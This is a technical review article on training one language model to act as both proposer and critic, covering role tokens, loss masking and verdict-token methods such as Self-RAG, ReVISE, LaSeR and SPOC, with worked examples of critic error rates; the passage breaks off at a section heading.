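# One language model as proposer and critic: role tokens, self-checking and the comparison with multi-model debate

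## How one model is given two roles

A language model is a program that continues text. In a proposer–critic design, one such model writes an answer as the proposer, then assesses that answer as the critic. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, are the same in both roles. Only the input text differs, so something in it has to signal whether an answer or a criticism should come next. The signal can be a special symbol with a learned meaning, the header of a chat message, a written instruction, or the passage's position in the transcript.

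One set of weights takes less storage and fewer computing resources to serve than two. But a model that has made a mistake may repeat it when checking its own answer.

### Tokens and the tables behind them

Language models read and write tokens, which *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) defines as words, pieces of words or characters from a finite vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The surrounding program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit. In training, the model computes the same probabilities on existing text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next,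 and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

A language model uses two tables to convert between tokens and its internal vectors, which are lists of numbers. The input table, or embedding table, has one row per token, and each row is the vector that represents that token inside the network. The output table also has one row per token. The model multiplies its last internal vector by each row to get a score for that token, then converts the scores to probabilities. Some models use a single table for both steps, in which case the tables are called tied. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses tied tables, while many larger models keep two separate ones.

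A special token is a vocabulary entry that stands for a signal and not for ordinary text. The end token is one. To add another, an engineer

- gives it an unused number in the vocabulary, and makes sure that the software which splits text into tokens treats it as one indivisible unit;
- appends a row for it to the input table and, if the tables are untied, another to the output table;
- fills the new rows with starting values, commonly small random numbers or the average of the existing rows;
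- fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on examples in which the token always precedes the same kind of passage.

Before fine-tuning, the role token has no meaning. Its embedding is a row of averages, which only adds noise in front of a maths problem. Fine-tuning gives the token its meaning by changing both that row and the model's other weights, so that the model produces different text after the token.

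In a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors and separate input and output embedding tables, two role tokens (one for proposing, one for criticising) need 2 × 2 × 4,096 = 16,384 new parameters, or about 0.0002% of an eight-billion-parameter model. Half of these hardly matter if the program always inserts the role token, because the model never has to predict it and the two output rows only need to give the tokens low scores. Any skill the critic has must therefore be stored almost entirely in the shared weights, and the role token selects it.

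### Two distributions and one loss

The proposer and the critic use the same weights θ but receive different inputs. The proposer receives a problem x and a role signal r, and generates an answer y from the distribution p(y | x, r = propose). The critic receives the problem, the proposed answer and a different role signal, and generates a criticism c from p(c | x, y, r = critique).

Training on both roles at once means adding their losses:

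L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, r = propose, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − λ Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, y, r = critique, c₁…cₜ₋₁)

The first sum runs over the tokens of the answer and the second over the tokens of the criticism. The weight λ sets how much the critic's errors count relative to the proposer's. At λ = 0, the model gets no training as a critic. Since both sums depend on the same θ, an update for one role also changes how the model performs the other.

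Neither sum includes the problem tokens or the role tokens. Engineers exclude them with loss masking, which multiplies each position's loss by one if it should count and by zero if it should not. *VETTA* (2026), a method for training models over many turns, follows a typical rule by counting generated tokens up to and including the first end token and masking instructions, earlier history and messages from the environment. The model still conditions on masked tokens but is not trained to produce them.

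In an invented example, the problem is 17 × 6, and the proposer first writes 112 instead of the correct answer, 102. The example counts every number, sign and word as one token.

| Positions | Tokens | Where they come from | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 × 6 = | the program inserts them | no |
| 5 | role token for proposing | the program inserts it | no |
| 6–7 | 112, then the end token | the model samples them | no: the answer is wrong |
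| 8 | role token for criticising | the program inserts it | no |
| 9–17 | 60 + 42 = 102 , not 112, then the end token | the model samples them | yes, with weight λ |
| 18 | role token for proposing | the program inserts it | no |
| 19–20 | 102, then the end token | the model samples them | yes, with weight 1 |

Of the twenty tokens, the program inserts seven and the model samples thirteen. Eleven of the sampled tokens count towards the loss. The other two, the wrong answer and its end token, are excluded because including them would train the proposer to write 112, but they stay in the context so that the critic can see the answer it is criticising. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, also mask the tokens of incorrect messages when they fine-tune. The example also shows why λ is useful. The critic contributes nine terms to the loss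 and the proposer two, so at λ = 1 the critic has more weight simply because criticisms are longer than answers. Setting λ to 2/9 would give the two roles equal total weight.

The training described so far needs a good text to imitate, but reinforcement learning with a checkable reward does not. The model samples its own outputs, a program such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests scores them, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well. Many versions also lower the probability of outputs that score badly, and in those versions the wrong answer 112 can stay in the loss. The critic can have a checkable reward too, because a program that can mark 112 as wrong can also be used to score the critic's verdict on it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training one model by alternating between the proposer's reward and the critic's.

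### Four ways of marking a role, and a token that marks something else

The table above uses a dedicated role token, which costs one position per passage and requires access to the weights.

Chat message headers can also mark the two roles. Chat models receive a conversation as a single stream of tokens, in which special tokens open each message and label its source as system, user, assistant or tool. A program can use these labels, for instance by moving the proposer's answer from an assistant message to a user message before asking for a criticism. The model learned to treat the sources differently during chat training, so it needs no new vocabulary.

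A role prompt assigns the role in ordinary language. *SEPAL* (2026), which prints its prompts in full, tells the actor to solve the problem "directly and concisely". Its 24-word critic prompt begins, "Check the decisive fact or calculation in the Actor response." The prompt often requires a particular output format. In *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026), one shared model gets a role label, a short description and a list of fields to fill in. The critic's fields are its feedback and whether the answer is correct. Role prompts work without fine-tuning, including on a model behind a company's interface, which probably explains much of their popularity.

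Position in the transcript can also indicate the role, without a label. In SPOC, the system of Zhao and colleagues, solutions and checks alternate and open with the same assistant header, so the model has to work out from the context which comes next.

In practice, these ways of separating roles overlap. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training cooperating agents, lets several agents run on one model and distinguishes them by a combination of prompts, inputs and outputs, and positions in the workflow.

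Verdict tokens are also special tokens, and are common in papers on the subject, but they differ from role tokens. The program places a role token before a passage to set what kind of passage it will be, whereas the model itself emits a verdict token after a passage to record a judgement on it. A verdict token therefore has to count in the loss and needs a working row in the output table. In *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025), the model finishes an answer and then produces either the end token or a token that means "refine". The refine token is also a little like a role token, because once written it cues the revised answer.

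### Where the idea comes from

Researchers conditioned language models on a code at the start of the text before chat models existed. Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce Research trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter text generator, on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code naming its source. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) puts the number of codes at around 50. Ordinary language models learn p(x), whereas CTRL learned p(x | c), where c is the code. The formula is the same for a role token.

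Given the opening words "A knife" and the code for horror fiction, CTRL wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. Given the same words and the code for product reviews, it wrote that the knife does its job well and rated it 4.0. A few codes selected a task, either question answering or translation, instead of a style, and these are the most similar to role tokens. However, CTRL's codes were readable words or web addresses used from the start of training, while a role token is usually added later, to a model that already writes well without it. CTRL also had no code that made the model assess what it had just written.

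According to *RL4F* (2023), Saunders and colleagues trained a single GPT-3-style model in 2022 to answer, criticise and revise. *RL4F* itself argues for a small separate critic, because the large model can then stay unchanged and the critic takes far less compute to train. *Self-RAG* (2023) cites CTRL as a forerunner, but its model generates the special tokens as verdicts on its own text instead of receiving them as input.

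### Does a role token do anything that a prompt does not?

Dedicated role tokens are rare in published systems where one model both proposes and criticises. Most use headers, prompts, position or verdict tokens instead.

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. It translates planning problems from English into PDDL, a formal language, so that a conventional planning program can solve them. A single Qwen2.5-7B model plays three roles. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge (the critic) scores it, and the Editor repairs it using the planner's error messages. Each role has its own learned vector, which goes in front of the context as a role token's input row would. The joint loss is of the kind given above, with weights of 1 for the Actor, 0.5 for the Editor and 0.3 for the Judge.

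It is an imperfect example, though. The roles differ by more than the learned vector, since about 5% of the parameters are specific to one role or another. The Judge also returns a single number through its own output layer rather than writing criticism.

With at most six calls to the planner per problem, the system solved 70.8% of the problems in the PlanBench benchmark. The same base model solved 49.8% when prompted to refine its own work using feedback from the same planner. The 21-point gap can't be attributed to the role vectors, because the first system was trained on the task with reinforcement learning and the second was only prompted. Zhang and colleagues also ran an ablation (a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes), but they removed whole roles rather than replacing the learned vector with a written instruction.

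A direct comparison of role tokens and prompts would use the same model and training data in both arms, with a dedicated token marking the role in one and a prompt in the other. No published comparison of this kind has turned up for proposer and critic roles, but there are two related ones.

*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), which trains a model on images and text, compares role prompts on fully shared weights with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that differ by role. The prompts averaged 86.85 on tests of compositional understanding and 61.03 on a broader set of tests, while the adapters averaged 86.41 and 60.78. The extra parameters for each role therefore did not improve either average. An adapter is much larger than a role token's embedding row, so this result makes it slightly less likely that a token would have beaten the prompt, though this is an inference from a different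 comparison.

The other is closer in form. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false arithmetic claim in a model's own reasoning, kept the problems where the model carried on without correcting it, and then asked for an audit. Across conditions, they changed only how they presented the claim and kept its wording the same. With Qwen2.5-72B and 30 problems, the following shares of audits named and rejected the claim:

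| How the claim appeared | Claim named and rejected |
|---|---|
| only inside the model's own reasoning | 16.7% |
| repeated in bare brackets | 33.3% |
| repeated after the word "note" | 36.7% |
| repeated inside a meaningless text tag | 40.0% |
| repeated in a system message, tagged as memory | 70.0% |

Plain-text markers helped, and a real message header combined with the memory tag helped much more (21 problems out of 30, against 12 for the best text marker). This is some evidence that special tokens can have an effect that ordinary characters lack. But the last step changed the tag as well as the header, and a nonsense tag in the system message did worse than the memory tag, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to the header. The header also marks the text being judged rather than telling the model to be a critic. Relabelling did not clearly improve the answers either. When Chen and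 colleagues scored only the final answer, the differences were at most 17 points in either direction, and none was statistically significant. The model had often silently worked out the right value but left the false claim uncorrected.

Without the missing experiment I can only guess, but replacing the 24-word prompt with a dedicated role token would probably have a small effect. A model fine-tuned for long enough on one fixed prompt learns a meaning for the whole string, so the prompt acts as a long role token. A dedicated token might still save a few positions per call, and ordinary text in the problem could not reproduce it by accident.

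### Judges, debates and the two errors of a critic

A judge is a third party, human or model, who decides after reading the proposer and the critic. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) includes a prompt for a judge, in the form of a moderator who weighs both sides' answers and either names a winner or sends them into another round. A debate is an exchange of answers and criticisms over several rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a common form in which each participant first answers alone, then reads the others' responses from the previous round and answers again. A debate is called multi-model if the participants have different weights and multi-copy if they are several runs of one model.

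A critic can make two kinds of error in any of these arrangements, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish them. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| | Critic passes the answer | Critic calls the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (80) | correct acceptance: 72 | false rejection: 8 |
| Answer is wrong (20) | false acceptance: 10 | correct rejection: 10 |

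The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the critic calls wrong, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. This critic gives the correct verdict on 82 of the 100 answers, only two more than a critic that passed every answer and so caught no errors.

Which error is worse depends on what happens next. A false rejection wastes a second attempt and may replace a right answer with a wrong one, while a false acceptance leaves a wrong answer as the output. Zhang and colleagues considered false acceptances worse, and gave their Judge's penalty for them twice the weight of its penalty for false rejections.

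The false acceptance rate also depends on which model made the mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested critics on mathematics answers from models of different strengths and found that they caught a smaller share of the wrong answers when the model that wrote them was stronger. A strong model's errors tend to look like good work, so they are harder to spot than the often blatant errors of a weak one. This is a problem when one model fills both roles, because training that improves the proposer also makes its mistakes harder for the critic to find.

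## Self-RAG and ReVISE: tokens that record a verdict

Because a model predicts a verdict token like any other token, the surrounding program can read how much probability the model gave to "supported" or "wrong", whichever token it emits. Designers use this probability to rank candidate answers, weight votes and decide how readily to send an answer back for revision.

### Self-RAG's four groups of tokens

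Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages related to a request and adds them to the model's context before it answers. Usually, the program fetches a fixed number of passages for every request, even one that needs none, and nothing ensures that the answer agrees with the passages. *Self-RAG*, by Akari Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM, addresses both problems. They released the paper in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in May 2024.

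They extended the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with four groups of what they call reflection tokens:

| Group | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | whether a search would help with the next sentence | yes, no, continue with the passage already found |
| IsRel | whether a passage is useful for the request | relevant, irrelevant |
| IsSup | whether the passage supports the sentence just written | fully, partially, not at all |
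| IsUse | whether the whole response is helpful | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Retrieve is a command to the search program, and the tokens in the other three groups record verdicts. None of these verdicts covers factual accuracy. IsSup records how well a passage supports a sentence, so a sentence that faithfully repeats a false passage counts as fully supported. IsUse excludes accuracy by definition.

Self-RAG's training starts with labels from a stronger model, GPT-4. Asai and colleagues gave it a written instruction and a few examples for each group of tokens, and collected from 3,831 (IsUse) to 19,317 (IsRel) labels per group. They checked 20 labels per group by hand and agreed with 95% of those for Retrieve and IsRel, 90% for IsSup and 80% for IsUse.

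Next, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the labels to make a separate critic. On labels held back from training, the critic matched GPT-4 in 93.8% of cases for Retrieve, 93.5% for IsSup, 80.2% for IsRel and 73.5% for IsUse. On IsUse, it often mixed up scores of 4 and 5.

The critic then annotated a corpus of about 146,000 requests and responses from public datasets. Wherever it predicted that a search would help, a retriever fetched passages, and the critic graded each passage against each sentence of the response. The software inserted one passage per sentence, with the verdict tokens around it. It chose a relevant passage that at least partly supported the sentence, or a random one if no passage qualified.

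Finally, they trained the generator, a second Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on the annotated corpus with the ordinary next-token loss:

L = − log p(y, r | x)

Here x is the request, y the response and r the reflection tokens. The retrieved passages stay in the context but do not count in the loss. The generator learns to write the verdicts along with the sentences, so the critic is not needed after training. The critic runs over the corpus once, whereas reinforcement learning would have kept a reward model running throughout training.

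The verdicts lose accuracy because the critic imitates GPT-4 and the generator imitates the critic. If the errors of GPT-4 and the critic are independent, the critic matches a human on roughly 0.90 × 0.935 = 84% of support verdicts and 0.80 × 0.735 = 59% of usefulness scores, and the generator adds its own imitation errors. These estimates are rough because the human-agreement figures (0.90 and 0.80) rest on only 20 labels each. The generator also learned its verdicts on responses that people and other models had written, so it had no practice at judging its own mistakes.

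### From token probabilities to a score for each passage

When the model is in use, the program first compares the probabilities of the two main Retrieve tokens, yes and no. It searches if p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)] exceeds a threshold. Asai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 for most tasks and at 0 for ASQA, a set of long-form questions whose answers need citations.

The model then writes one candidate sentence for each retrieved passage d, and the program scores each candidate:

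f(yₜ, d) = p(yₜ | x, d, y₁…yₜ₋₁) + w₁ · s(IsRel) + w₂ · s(IsSup) + w₃ · s(IsUse)

The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. Each s comes from the probabilities of the tokens in its group, rescaled to add up to 1:

- s(IsRel) = p(relevant)
- s(IsSup) = p(fully) + 0.5 · p(partially)
- s(IsUse) = −1 · p(1) − 0.5 · p(2) + 0 · p(3) + 0.5 · p(4) + 1 · p(5)

The program keeps the two best partial responses after each sentence and returns the best complete one. A stricter variant throws out any sentence for which the model emits the "no support" token.

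An invented example shows what the weights do. Two passages lead to two candidate sentences:

| | Sentence probability | s(IsRel) | s(IsSup) | s(IsUse) | Score at default weights | Score with w₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| Candidate B | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 2.10 | 1.75 |

Candidate A wins at the default weights because its passage supports it better, but B wins without the support term. The two tie at w₂ = 0.625, and an operator can set the weight above or below that value without retraining.

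### What the reflection tokens bought

The most informative baseline in *Self-RAG* is a Llama 2 of the same size, fine-tuned on the same requests and responses but without reflection tokens or passages. It receives retrieved passages only at test time. The 2023 version of ChatGPT with retrieval provides a rough reference point for performance.

| Task | Self-RAG 7B | Llama 2 7B, same pairs | ChatGPT with retrieval |
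|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (questions on obscure subjects) | 54.9 | 48.7 | 50.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 66.4 | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| PubHealth (checking health claims) | 72.4 | 64.3 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 67.3 | 65.8 | 75.3 |
| Biographies (factual precision) | 81.2 | 78.2 | not given |
| ASQA, correctness | 30.0 | 31.0 | 40.7 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 66.9 | 5.0 | 65.1 |

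Self-RAG beats the matched Llama 2 by 1.5 to 9.1 points on the first five tasks. On ASQA, citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentences, rises from 5.0 to 66.9, while correctness falls by a point. So the tokens helped most with agreement between a sentence and its source, which is what they record.

The improvement in that comparison could have come from the reflection tokens or from the passages in the training text. Asai and colleagues therefore trained another variant on 50,000 examples, without reflection tokens and always with the top retrieved passage included. It performed much worse than a Self-RAG model trained on the same number of examples. At test time, removing the IsSup term from the scoring hurt performance on ASQA, and always using only the top passage caused a large drop on both PopQA and ASQA. Raising the IsSup weight improved citation precision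 but made the text less fluent, since longer, smoother answers tend to contain more claims that no passage supports.

Self-RAG also relied heavily on its retrieved passages. Among the questions it answered correctly on PopQA and TriviaQA, the answer was missing from the retrieved text only 2% of the time, against 15–20% for three instruction-tuned models. This reliance is useful unless the documents are poor, when it becomes a weakness. Human annotators mostly agreed with the IsRel and IsSup tokens in a sample of 50 outputs for each of two tasks, but that sample is too small to estimate how often the model marks an unsupported sentence as supported.

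Researchers still use the system as a reference point. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) uses the 7-billion-parameter version as a baseline for filling in facts about obscure subjects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it alongside CRAG, which gives part of the critic's job to a separate evaluator that grades each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If no document passes, the program searches the web. Because CRAG grades documents before the model writes anything, it can catch a bad source but can't detect when the model misreports a good one.

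### ReVISE: the verdict is also the switch

Self-RAG uses its tokens to choose between candidates, and the model never goes back to repair a sentence. In ReVISE, which Lee and colleagues at KAIST and Yonsei University released in February 2025, the model judges its first answer by emitting either an end token or a refine token. If it emits the refine token, it writes a second attempt with the first still in its context.

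No stronger model supplies the labels. Lee and colleagues began with a Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions, sampled several answers to each training problem, and compared the final results with the known ones. From the right and wrong samples they built preference pairs, each consisting of a continuation to encourage and one to discourage:

| Sampled answer | Context | Encouraged | Discouraged |
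|---|---|---|---|
| right (both stages) | the problem | the answer, then the end token | the answer, then the refine token |
| wrong (stage 1) | the problem and the wrong answer | the refine token | the end token |
| wrong (stage 2) | the problem and the wrong answer | the refine token, then the reference solution | the end token |

Stage 1 trains the model to give only the verdict. Stage 2 starts from that model and adds the repair. The repair in the training text is always the dataset's reference solution, so the model learns when to revise from its own samples and what to write afterwards from the dataset.

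The loss has two terms in both stages. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the encouraged continuation. The other comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the encouraged continuation relative to the discouraged one, measured against the starting model M₀. DPO gives each continuation y an implicit reward

r(x, y) = β · log [M(y | x) / M₀(y | x)]

and training widens the gap between the two rewards. For a right answer ŷ, both continuations contain the same ŷ, so its probability cancels out of the gap and leaves

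β · { log [M(end | x, ŷ) / M₀(end | x, ŷ)] − log [M(refine | x, ŷ) / M₀(refine | x, ŷ)] }

The DPO preference term therefore trains only the verdict, while the next-token term trains the answer. Wrong answers, such as 112 in the multiplication example, are part of the context, so no loss applies to them. Without the DPO term, accuracy fell by 10.3%.

The order of training mattered too. When Lee and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on all the pairs at once, it solved 22.6% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, barely more than the 22.1% from plain fine-tuning on worked solutions. When they trained the same model in two stages, it solved 28.1%.

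ReVISE measures the verdicts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Training on everything at once gave 71%, and training in two stages gave 76%. The verdicts were slightly better after stage 1 than after stage 2, so learning to repair answers made the model slightly worse at judging them.

### ReVISE's gains, and votes weighted by confidence

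The table shows accuracy in percent for ReVISE and for the best of the other fine-tuning methods that Lee and colleagues tried. Those methods train the model on worked solutions, and some also use its own correct samples, but none teaches it to give a verdict. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Best other method, one answer | ReVISE, one answer | Best other method, five samples | ReVISE, five samples |
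|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 26.2 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 35.6 | 37.6 |

ReVISE leads everywhere, but its margins are small in absolute terms. Its 0.8-point lead on MATH-500 amounts to four problems. The models are also weak and fail most of these problems, and a weak model's errors are easier to spot. An instruction-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter model started higher, at 48.6% on GSM8K. ReVISE raised its score to 52.3%, while two methods that trained directly on solutions lowered it to 41.9% and 44.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that ReVISE avoided this drop because it uses the reference solutions only as second attempts.

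With five samples, the other methods take a majority vote. ReVISE gives each sampled answer a vote equal to the probability of the end token after it, and the answer with the largest total wins:

y* = the answer y that maximises Σ p(end | x, yᵢ), summed over the samples i that gave y

As an invented example, suppose two samples give the answer 12, with end-token probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and a third gives 15, with 0.80. A plain vote returns 12, but the weighted vote returns 15 because 0.80 is more than the combined 0.55 for 12. On GSM8K with eight samples, the weighted vote scored 33.9% and a plain vote among the same model's answers scored 33.2%, so most of the benefit of sampling came from the voting itself.

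Lee and colleagues compared ReVISE with a version that stopped at the refine token and kept the first answer, and with another that discarded the first answer and sampled a new one. ReVISE beat both on GSM8K and MATH, so the second attempt gained something from having the failed one in context, even though the refine token didn't specify what was wrong.

### Setting the threshold

ReVISE revises when the refine token is more probable than the end token, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 if no other token has much probability. Nothing obliges a user to keep it there. The following numbers are invented. A model answers 100 problems, 60 of them correctly, and after each answer the program reads p(refine):

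| p(refine) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 42 | 8 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| above 0.5 | 6 | 20 |

Take an answer with p(refine) = 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5 it stands, and at a threshold of 0.3 it goes back for revision. Over all 100 answers, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 20 of 40 = 50% | 8 of 40 = 20% |
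| False rejection rate | 6 of 60 = 10% | 18 of 60 = 30% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 74 | 74 |

The two settings have the same overall accuracy but make very different errors. Which is better depends on how often revision repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones. If it repairs a quarter of the wrong answers it receives and spoils a sixth of the right ones, the higher threshold ends with 60 + 5 − 1 = 64 right answers and the lower one with 60 + 8 − 3 = 65. If it spoils half of the right ones instead, the higher threshold ends with 62 and the lower one with 59, which is fewer than the 60 without a critic.

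In the example, half the answers in that band are wrong, so a probability of 0.35 does not mean a 35% chance of error. Training has pushed the token's probability in the correct direction, but someone has to check it against answers of known correctness before choosing a threshold. Random sampling uses no threshold, so the model would emit the refine token after this answer 35% of the time and let the answer stand otherwise.

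Moving the threshold trades one error for the other but does not help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Counting ties within a band as half, the invented counts give an AUROC of about 79%, slightly better than the 76% that Lee and colleagues measured. Even a critic slightly better than theirs would therefore face a trade-off about this severe.

### LaSeR: a score from a token the model never writes

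A verdict token whose probability has to approach 1 disturbs the distribution that the model also uses for writing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, found a way to keep the disturbance tiny. They chose a special token that the model had no use for, such as one reserved for marking the start of an image, and trained its probability immediately after the end of a solution to carry the verdict:

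s = β · [log p(z | x, y) − c]

Here z is the chosen token, x the problem and y the finished solution. The constant c is the average log-probability of z before training, about −23 for the Qwen models, and β is 0.1. Training pushes s towards 1 for correct solutions and towards 0 for wrong ones. A solution passes if s is above 0.5.

| log p(z) | p(z) | Score s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | about 2 in a million | 1.0 | right |
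| −18 | about 15 in a billion | 0.5 | cut-off |
| −23 | about 1 in ten billion | 0.0 | wrong |

The token z is about 22,000 times as probable after a right solution as after a wrong one, yet the model almost never emits it. The program reads the verdict from z's probability, which has almost no effect on the text, so strictly speaking z is not a verdict token.

The formula comes from a standard result in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model earns a reward r for a correct one-token verdict and pays a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its starting distribution p₀. The best policy multiplies each token's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the total to 1, which gives

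r = β · log [p(z | x, y) / p₀(z | x, y)] + β · log Z

where Z is the rescaling factor. An unused token begins with a probability of about e⁻²³, and multiplying that by e¹⁰ still leaves almost nothing, so Z is very close to 1 and its logarithm drops out. The starting probability hardly varies between problems either, which is why one constant can replace it. With an ordinary word such as "Yes", the step would be less safe. Yang and colleagues put the starting probability of common words below e⁻⁹, and at that upper limit the neglected term would be e¹ ≈ 2.7, larger than the 1 it is supposed to be negligible beside.

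LaSeR uses ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with an answer checker supplying the reward, and adds the squared difference between s and the true reward to the loss. It weights right and wrong solutions so that the more common kind does not dominate. Yang and colleagues also tried using the next-token loss instead to train the verdict tokens towards a probability of 1, but this markedly lowered the rewards the model earned for its solutions.

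They measured verdicts by an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. In terms of error rates, it combines 1 minus the false rejection rate with 1 minus the false acceptance rate. These are averages over competition-style mathematics benchmarks, three for the smallest model and five for the others:

| Starting model | Problems solved, ordinary RL | Problems solved, LaSeR | Verdict F1, ordinary RL | Verdict F1, LaSeR | Verdict F1, separate 72B reward model |
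|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker 3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 |

The last column shows results for an outside model judging the same solutions as LaSeR. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, a score that requires computing one extra token did about as well as a reward model ten times the size. Problem-solving improved much less, by at most two points.

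Despite averages near 80%, some critics are lopsided. On the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school competition, the Open-Reasoner-Zero version gave correct verdicts on 87.2% of solutions, but its F1 was only 64.6. Since it solved about 19% of the problems, those figures imply that it rejected roughly half of its right solutions and accepted only a few percent of its wrong ones. A critic can reach high accuracy on a hard exam by rejecting most solutions, because most of them are wrong.

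Results were also weaker outside mathematics. When Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general reasoning questions, F1 during training stayed between 65% and 70%. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, and overlapped more on the harder GPQA-Diamond. Yang and colleagues also used the scores as an additional training reward, as they had for mathematics, but this made the model worse. The scores still improved weighted voting. The researchers suspect both the model's weaker grasp of these subjects and noise from the small model that graded its answers. Grading noise matters for any attempt to extend the method beyond mathematics, because exact answer checkers are rare in other subjects.

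### One-token verdicts in 2026

Two papers from spring 2026 keep the one-token verdict but use ordinary words instead of new tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) asks the same model whether its answer is correct and takes the probability of "True" as its confidence, summing the probabilities of spellings such as "True" and "TRUE" that have separate vocabulary entries. The score uses only next-token probabilities, so the model does not have to generate any text to produce it.

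In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the model answers a question, rereads its answer and judges it with a single Y or N. It then receives the question, the answer and its verdict, and writes a final answer. The experimenters also record the network's internal vectors at the line break right after the first answer, before the instruction to verify. This tests LaSeR's underlying assumption that the model already holds a usable judgement by the time it finishes writing.

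### Where the verdict comes from and what it leaves out

Self-RAG's critic learned from GPT-4's labels, while the critics in ReVISE and LaSeR learned from the model's own samples, graded against known answers. A teacher model like GPT-4 can label anything, including whether a biography agrees with its source, but the student also learns the teacher's errors. Grading against known answers produces nearly error-free labels but limits training to problems with known answers.

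Training on the model's own samples also helps because they contain the kinds of mistakes the critic will have to detect. LaSeR takes this furthest by grading new solutions at every training step, so its examples reflect the proposer's current mistakes as it improves. ReVISE collects its samples before training on them, so they come from a slightly older version of the model.

A choice between two tokens carries at most one bit of information, and Self-RAG's three-way support verdict carries at most 1.6 bits. The token's probability adds a degree of confidence, but on the same single scale. ReVISE uses the same refine token for a slip in the last line and a misreading of the problem. Self-RAG provides some of the missing detail by using separate verdicts for separate questions and attaching verdicts to individual sentences, which at least shows where an unsupported claim is. By contrast,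 the written criticism in the multiplication example, "60 + 42 = 102, not 112", identifies the error and gives the correction.

Writing out its reasoning also lets the critic do more computation before giving a verdict. A one-token verdict comes from a single pass through the network after the answer is complete, although that pass can draw on everything the network worked out while producing the answer. A critic that writes first can redo the multiplication. Yang and colleagues accept that critics which reason in writing have outperformed those that return only a number. The ordinary RL models in their table wrote out an evaluation before their verdicts and did far worse than LaSeR's single number, but the gap probably reflects training more than format, because nobody had trained those models to verify. LaSeR includes no comparison with a critic trained to write its reasons on the same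 data.

A bare verdict also makes the system harder for a person to check. When ReVISE emits the refine token, the person has to solve the problem to find out whether the rejection was sound. They could check a written criticism line by line, although a reason that looks sound may not be what produced the verdict.

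## SPOC: proposer and verifier taking turns in one answer

ReVISE's refine token sends an answer back without giving a reason. SPOC (spontaneous self-correction), which Zhao and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, uses a short written criticism instead. The model writes a complete solution y₁ and then a verification v₁ of it. If the verification finds fault, a second solution and a second verification follow, and so on:

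τ = (y₁, v₁, y₂, v₂, …, y_L, v_L)

The response is meant to end when a solution passes verification. The model generates the whole sequence in one uninterrupted pass, whereas earlier systems stopped after each answer so that a program could insert a request for a correction. Zhao and colleagues call their critic a verifier, although it gives a reason as well as a verdict.

### How the turns are marked

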